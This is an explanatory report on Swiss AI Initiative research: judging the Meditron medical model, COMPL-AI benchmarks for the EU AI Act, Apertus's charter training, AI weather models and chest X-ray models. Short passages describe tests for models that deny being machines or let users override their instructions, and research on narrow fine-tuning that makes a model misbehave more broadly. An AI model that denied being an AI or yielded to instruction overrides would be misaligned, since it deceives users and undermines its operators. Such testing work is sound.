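A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters agree on 75% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance alone, kappa is 0.5.

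The team calculated a kappa for each of 204 human raters against the consensus of the others, and one for the judge against the whole panel. They repeated the calculation without ties, which left 156 raters.

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human kappa | 0.320 | 0.544 |
| Median human kappa | 0.292 | 0.526 |
| Judge's kappa | 0.232 | 0.487 |
| Share of human raters below the judge | 39.7% | 42.9% |

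The judge agrees with the panel less than the median clinician does, but the gap is fairly small. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues call the judge "statistically indistinguishable from a typical human rater" because its kappa lies within two standard deviations of the human mean. That test is very weak because human raters vary so much that a judge choosing at random, with a kappa of 0, would also pass, whether or not ties are included. With ties included, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's kappa (0.209 to 0.254) lies entirely below the interval for the human mean (0.289 to 0.353). The researchers also do not say in the appendix which language model served as the judge in this check.

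The scores on individual criteria show a more serious weakness. The next table shows how much higher, on average, the preferred answer scored than the rejected one.

| Criterion | Clinicians | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and relevance | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Clarity | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Sound logic | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Harmlessness | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Awareness of context | 0.74 | 0.28 |
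| Understanding of the question | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Communication | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Fairness | 0.48 | 0.03 |

Clinicians saw a clear difference in harmlessness between the answers they preferred and those they rejected, but the judge detected almost none. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Auto-MOOVE can't show whether a model is ready for use on these criteria. A high win rate is therefore very weak evidence that fine-tuning made a model safer.

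### What the judge can miss

The appendix has two cases where the judge preferred the MeditronFO version of Gemma to MedGemma. In the first, a CHUV radiologist asks how to scan an 18-year-old man after a severe bicycle accident. The patient is conscious but has unstable circulation and severe pain in the upper abdomen. Both answers recommend a CT scan with contrast for suspected internal bleeding.

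Meditron's answer adds a table of scanner settings "typical" of CHUV and a claim that the hospital has advanced dual-energy scanners. The judge picked this answer largely because of these details. But the question contains nothing about CHUV's equipment, and some of the details look invented. For example, the answer combines CARE Dose 4D, a Siemens feature, with iDose4, a feature from Philips, which makes competing scanners.

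The judge also failed to discuss medical differences between the answers and called both harmless. Meditron's protocol covers only the abdomen and pelvis, whereas MedGemma's includes the chest, another possible source of serious bleeding. Trauma teams often begin with bedside ultrasound when a patient is unstable, because a trip to the scanner can delay surgery. Meditron's answer mentions ultrasound before arguing for CT, and MedGemma's doesn't mention it.

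The second case concerns blood tests for a 14-year-old girl with a severe brain injury. The judge criticises MedGemma for omitting a protein called neurofilament light chain, then credits it two sentences later with including that protein. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues present both verdicts as reflecting real differences in clinical reasoning. Two examples can't show how often such errors occur, but a specialist would probably have caught these.

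### Tests with patients

All the results so far come from written cases. Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* reported that CHUV would begin testing Meditron in its emergency room in May 2026, after more than 300 health professionals had evaluated it on hypothetical cases the year before. Noémie Boillat, a doctor and researcher on the project, saw their participation as a sign of both strong interest and scepticism.

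It is unclear whether the emergency-room tests began on time. In June 2026, EPFLiGHT was still preparing multi-centre trials with CHUV under the name MED.USE. EPFL described a multi-year project with sites from Switzerland to Tanzania. The researchers plan to record whether clinicians follow the model's recommendations and how those decisions affect patients. They also want to find out whether AI can reduce unnecessary treatment.

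EPFL's announcement doesn't give a number of patients, comparison group, main outcome or registration number. These details matter because a trial that only records how doctors use Meditron can't show whether their patients would have done equally well without it. Elhassan and colleagues mention five clinical trials in their figures on MOOVE, but don't name them or say whether any involves Meditron.

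The ETH Board's *Where AI makes a real difference* announced plans for a large trial in several African countries, which may be part of MED.USE. Swissinfo described another project, MAM*AI, which aims to give midwives and other health workers in Zanzibar a version of Meditron for maternal care. At the time, Meditron was available only by invitation, as an app on a test platform.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reported that a different AI tool, tested in Kenya, was safe and improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The same could be true of Meditron, and neither MOOVE nor Auto-MOOVE would show it, so patient outcomes need to be measured separately.

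### Turning the EU AI Act into tests

The initiative also funds safety research that is not specific to medicine. One such project, COMPL-AI++, is led by Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. It is named after COMPL-AI, a framework that researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published in October 2024, before the initiative's open calls.

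The EU AI Act sets out broad duties, such as robustness and transparency, but does not specify how to measure them in a language model. COMPL-AI translates six of the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements and matches these with 27 benchmarks. The principles are human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. For example, one test checks whether a model denies being a machine, since the Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Another covers the cybersecurity requirement by checking whether a user can override a model's instructions.

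The researchers applied the framework to 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. They released the test software so other developers can run the same checks. But a good score doesn't prove that a model complies with the law, because the benchmarks reflect the researchers' own interpretation of the law and some duties, such as explaining a model's decisions, have no reliable test.

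The initiative's project list gives no results for COMPL-AI++, so it remains unclear what the project adds to the original framework.

### Building safety into training

Robert West's project at EPFL, "From Training a Model to Raising a Model", is about student-teacher pretraining for safe AI. Developers usually pretrain a model on text and correct its behaviour afterwards. The project's name suggests that a teacher model would guide the student during pretraining, before it learns unwanted behaviour. The initiative lists no model, data or results for this project either.

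Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the Swiss AI Charter with Apertus as a set of principles for how the model should behave. Under the charter, a model should give accurate answers, admit uncertainty, communicate respectfully, avoid causing harm, and recognise the limits of its professional competence. It should also protect privacy, leave decisions to people, and never pretend to be human. Where values conflict, the charter draws on Swiss traditions of neutrality and compromise.

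The Apertus team used the charter in the final stage of training. For prompts on contested topics, a language model scored possible answers against the charter, and the training steered Apertus towards higher-scoring answers. Like Auto-MOOVE, this method depends on an automated judge.

MeditronFO starts from the versions of Apertus that have already had this training, but further fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned earlier. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on flawed data in one narrow field can make a model misbehave in others. Their checks for lost abilities did not test whether the model still followed the charter, so a hospital can't assume that a Meditron model based on Apertus does.

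## Models for weather, medical imaging and science

The initiative also supports models that work with data other than text. Its researchers have published detailed results on weather forecasting and chest X-rays, along with downloadable code or trained models.

### How a regional weather model works

A conventional weather forecast solves the equations of atmospheric physics step by step on a grid, which requires a supercomputer. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next. Most of these models cover the whole globe with grid points about 25 km apart, which is too coarse to represent an Alpine valley.

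In *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models*, Adamov, Oskarsson and colleagues (2025) trained models for two smaller regions with support from the initiative. One region is centred on Switzerland, with grid points 2.2 km apart, and the other on Denmark, with points 2.5 km apart.

The Swiss model takes the weather at two successive hours and predicts the change over the next hour. It condenses about 227,000 grid points into a coarser mesh, passes information between linked mesh points, and converts the result back to the original grid. The mesh needs both long and short links so that information can cross the region quickly. Running the model 120 times, feeding each prediction into the next run, produces a five-day forecast.

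A regional model can't predict a storm that is still outside its area, so the team also supplied global weather data for the surrounding region. Without these data, the forecasts went wrong within hours. A surrounding strip 400 km wide worked as well as one 1,600 km wide. Including the global data for the next time step also helped, because the model could then produce values that fit those at its border. The Swiss model improved further when the global data covered Switzerland too. With this added coverage, it partly simulates the weather and partly adds detail to a coarse global forecast.

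The team first trained the model to predict a single hour, using four years of MeteoSwiss analyses, which combine observations with a physical model to estimate the actual weather. They then trained it to predict four hours in a row, and finally twelve, so that it learned to handle its own errors. One Swiss model took 6,656 GPU hours before the twelve-hour stage. All the Swiss training runs together took 70,656 GPU hours, more than twice the limit for one of the initiative's small grants.

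### Why the forecasts look blurred

Training minimises the squared error:

error = average of weight × (forecast − actual value)²

The average covers all grid points, variables and forecast hours, and the weights balance the variables against each other. Minimising this error is a sensible goal, but it can favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a shower will bring 10 mm of rain to one of two valleys, and each is equally likely. A forecast that picks one valley has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm in both valleys always has an error of 50. Training therefore favours predicting weak rain in both valleys, although the shower will hit only one.

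### Results for Switzerland and Denmark

Adamov and colleagues compared the Swiss model with COSMO-E, a conventional MeteoSwiss forecast, over a year ending in October 2020. At 158 weather stations, the AI model had smaller errors for wind, pressure and, after the first few hours, rain. Temperature errors were similar for the first 12 hours. After that, COSMO-E was more accurate, mainly because the AI model's forecasts were too cold in the Alps. A five-day forecast took one minute on a single GH200 chip.

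The result for rain is less impressive than it looks, because squared error favors blurred forecasts and the AI model spread rain over areas that were too wide. It also predicted strong wind and heavy rain too rarely. In a forecast made three days before storm Ciara hit Switzerland in February 2020, it correctly placed high winds in Alpine valleys but underestimated some peak wind speeds. MeteoSwiss has since moved from COSMO to a newer model, ICON, so this comparison gives little indication of how the AI model would do against today's forecasts.

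The Danish model was less successful. The conventional forecast was more accurate across the model's whole region. At 50 stations within Denmark, the AI model had slightly smaller errors for the first 12 hours, but this may be because its starting data included a few extra station observations.

The team released its code, the final models and a two-month sample of the Swiss data.

### MeteoSwiss's Varda model

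MeteoSwiss presented its own AI forecasting system in October 2026. In *Varda-single-1.0*, Pennino, Zanetta and colleagues (2026) describe a model that they trained on Alps, with grid points 1 km apart over the Alpine region. In their acknowledgements, they thank CSCS and the European programme that gave them time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, but do not mention the Swiss AI Initiative, so Varda doesn't count as the initiative's work. Still, Carlos Osuna and Oliver Fuhrer of MeteoSwiss worked on both efforts.

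Varda covers the whole globe on a 31 km grid that narrows to 1 km over the Alps, so it needs no separate global forecast. One network forecasts the weather in six-hour steps, and another fills in the hours between. A five-day forecast therefore takes 20 steps instead of 120 hourly ones, so errors build up over fewer steps.

The main network was trained first on 45 years of global data and then on 19 years of detailed regional data. A final stage used the kind of analyses that MeteoSwiss uses to start its daily forecasts. It had 1,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 for the main regional stage, but reduced the error in temperature forecasts 60 hours ahead by 25%. Other weather services may find this the most useful result, because it suggests that even a long historical record cannot replace some training on current operational data.

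In a test from April 2025 to March 2026, Varda roughly matched the 1 km version of ICON, which forecasts 33 hours ahead, and generally beat the 2 km version, which forecasts five days ahead. But Varda's forecasts are blurred. During a spell of valley winds at Sion, Varda predicted about 5 metres per second, while stations measured about 8. On 2 July 2025, thunderstorms brought up to 143 mm of rain in six hours, but Varda predicted at most 45 mm.

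That blurring was already present in the first six-hour step, so it can't come from errors accumulating over a long forecast. Pennino and colleagues conclude that better rain forecasts need a different training objective rather than a finer grid. MeteoSwiss now runs Varda every three hours alongside its conventional models and has released the trained networks.

### Stability beyond two weeks

Climate researchers need simulations that span years. An AI weather model can run that long by using each prediction as the input for the next, but some models drift into impossible weather. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine existing models for two simulated years from 1 January 2021. The models included Microsoft's Aurora, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and AIFS from the European weather centre ECMWF. The initiative supported the study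 but did not build any of the nine.

Despite the title, the researchers tested whether the simulated weather stays plausible, not whether it matches the real weather on a given day. They compared the models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and used three measures:

- **Blow-up** is exponential growth in the highest or lowest value on the globe. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the researchers looked for the first 30-day period in which such a line fits closely (R² above 0.9).
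- **Loss of seasons** means that the strength of weather patterns larger than 5,000 km stays outside its normal range for at least 45 days. The main text sets the limit at twice the usual range between years, but the appendix uses the range itself.
- **Sharpness** is the energy in patterns smaller than 250 km, divided by the same figure for ERA5. A value below 1 means a blurred forecast, and a value well above 1 means false detail.

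The table shows the results for air temperature near the ground.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Days to blow-up | Days to loss of seasons | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,300 | over 730 | over 730 | 0.8 |
| SFNO | 289 | over 730 | over 730 | 0.8 |
| DLESyM | 3.5 | over 730 | over 730 | 0.03 |
| Pangu | 256 | over 730 | 181 | 0.7 |
| FuXi | 4,700 | 431 | 185 | 2,000 |
| GraphCast | 36.7 | 360 | 228 | 3.7 |
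| GenCast | 57 | 76 | 96 | 1.0 |
| AIFS | 253 | 41 | 599 | 0.6 |
| FourCastNet | 75 | 8 | 60 | 900,000 |

Aurora and SFNO remained stable and kept their seasonal cycles in all nine variables tested. DLESyM did the same for the variables it predicts, but it predicts only two of the nine and its output is very blurred. Six of AIFS's nine variables never blew up, so it performed better overall than it appears to here. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the largest model blew up and the smallest did not.

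A better explanation is how a model responds to small errors. When the researchers added random noise to the starting weather, Aurora and SFNO removed it and returned to realistic conditions, while GraphCast's error grew exponentially. Aurora also recovered when they replaced the starting weather with a picture of a cat. In GraphCast and AIFS, instability began as excess fine detail, then spread to larger patterns.

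A stable model might be replaying weather from its training data, so the researchers measured how far each simulated state was from its two closest matches in that data. A copied state would be much closer to one match than to the other, but for Aurora and SFNO the two distances stayed almost equal for a year.

The models' seasons come largely from the date, which most of them receive as an input. When the team gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but the date of 1 June, the model produced June weather within days. Pangu doesn't receive the date, which probably explains why it settled into a state that never changes.

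To find out what makes Aurora stable, the team trained small versions from scratch, changing one component at a time. Most changes did not affect stability. A version trained without the date was stable but had no seasons, and cutting the model from 113 million to 21 million parameters also removed the realistic seasonal cycle. The version with the coarsest grid and 24-hour steps, a design similar to that of most AI climate models, reproduced the seasons best.

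Despite these results, Aurora is not yet a climate model. In ten-year runs, Aurora and DLESyM made hot extremes too mild, and none of the three stable models consistently matched how often extremes occur. All nine models were trained on past weather, so Lehmann and colleagues do not expect them to be reliable in a changed climate. The team released the code for its stability measures.

### Answering questions about chest X-rays

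RadVLM answers questions about chest X-rays, whereas the Meditron models were tested on written cases. A team led from the University of Zurich developed RadVLM with the initiative's support. *RadVLM* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a doctor can ask the model for a report, a list of abnormalities or the position of a finding, and then ask follow-up questions.

RadVLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a series of vectors, and a small adapter converts these into a form that a language model can process. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. It also gives positions as text, using four numbers for the corners of a box around the finding.

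The team started from LLaVA-OneVision, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned all three of its parts on more than a million examples from public X-ray collections. About three quarters of the examples train the model to write a report or list abnormalities. Others train it to locate an organ, an abnormality or the feature described by a phrase from a report.

The collections contained no conversations, so GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, generated about 83,000 from the reports, labels and box positions, without the images. Fine-tuning took about 12 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 GPU hours.

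The table compares RadVLM with the best of the other models tested on each task. RadGraph F1 measures how well the findings in a generated report match those in the original. GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically important errors. For positions, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together.

| Task | Measure | RadVLM | Best other model |
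|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | RadGraph F1 (%) | 17.7 | 20.9 (CheXagent) |
| Writing reports | GREEN (%) | 24.9 | 28.5 (CheXagent) |
| Locating anatomy | Average precision (%) | 85.3 | 19.8 (MAIRA-2) |
| Locating abnormalities | Average precision (%) | 35.7 | 26.0 (CheXagent) |
| Locating a phrase from a report | Average precision (%) | 82.8 | 80.1 (MAIRA-2) |
| Conversation | GPT-4o score (0 to 10) | 6.95 | 4.66 (LLaVA-OneVision) |
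| Conversation with positions | GPT-4o score (0 to 10) | 6.55 | 4.09 (RaDialog) |

RadVLM also did better than two other models at listing abnormalities, with an average F1 score of 48.4%. F1 combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of actual findings that the model reports.

RadVLM's largest leads call for some caution. Unlike its two rivals, it was trained on the collection used for the anatomy test. The conversation test also favours RadVLM, because GPT-4o wrote the test conversations in the same way that a smaller version of GPT-4o wrote the training ones. GPT-4o also graded the answers. No radiologist judged RadVLM's answers, and its low score for locating abnormalities would be a serious weakness in a clinic.

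The model trained on all the tasks together scored 82.8% at locating phrases, compared with 64.6% for a version trained only on that task. Training on all the tasks also raised the score for listing abnormalities from 41.5% to 48.4%, while report writing stayed about the same. The team released the model and the training examples, so other groups can repeat these tests with doctors as judges.

### Learning from several views

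RadVLM takes a single frontal image, but a radiology examination often includes a side view too. In *Structure is Supervision*, Laguna, Agostini and colleagues (2025) use both views to train an image model with fewer labelled examples. Nine of the twelve authors also worked on RadVLM, but that overlap is not enough to credit the study to the initiative.

Their method, MVMAE, hides 90% of each X-ray and trains the model to reconstruct the missing parts. It also rewards the model for representing different views of the same examination in a similar way. The training objective is:

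total error = reconstruction error + β × difference between views

The weight β starts at zero and rises during training, so the model learns to reconstruct images before it has to match the views. This training doesn't require a doctor's labels. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on labelled examinations to recognise 14 kinds of findings.

The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random examination with a finding than to one without it. Guessing would give 50%. On three public collections combined, MVMAE reached 87.4%. The same network scored 84.8% without pretraining and 86.6% when it learned to reconstruct images but not to match views. Most of the gain therefore came from reconstruction, and matching views added 0.8 points. CheXagent scored 86.3%, but the researchers trained only a final classification layer on top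 of it, so the comparison is not quite equal.

More strikingly, MVMAE needed about 5,000 labelled examinations to reach 80%, compared with 10,000 without view matching and 50,000 without pretraining. A version that also learned to predict the written reports did better when labels were scarce, but slightly worse on the full data. Hospitals with few labelled images may therefore benefit from also training on the reports they already have. The team has published its code.

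### Other funded fields and releases so far

The Swiss AI Initiative also funds a radiology project on 3D images, and four of its six leads co-wrote RadVLM. A cancer project plans to combine tissue images with genetic data and has leads from the university hospitals of Geneva, Zurich and Basel. The project list includes no models, datasets or papers for these two projects, or for those in chemistry, biology, physics, robotics and education.

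The table lists the weather and radiology studies, including the two that can't be credited to the initiative.

| Field | Work | Date | Released | Main result | Initiative's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional weather | Adamov and colleagues | April 2025 | Code, weights, data sample | Smaller errors than COSMO-E for wind, pressure and rain at Swiss stations | Yes |
| Long weather simulations | Lehmann and colleagues | May 2026 | Code | Aurora and SFNO stable for two years in all nine variables | Yes |
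| Chest X-rays | Deperrois and colleagues | 2025 | Weights, training examples | Best at locating findings, second to CheXagent on clinical measures of reports | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | Laguna and colleagues | 2025 | Code | 80% AUROC with a tenth of the labels needed without pretraining | Not established |
| Regional weather | Pennino and colleagues | October 2026 | Weights, configuration files | Roughly equal to the 1 km ICON forecast | None acknowledged |
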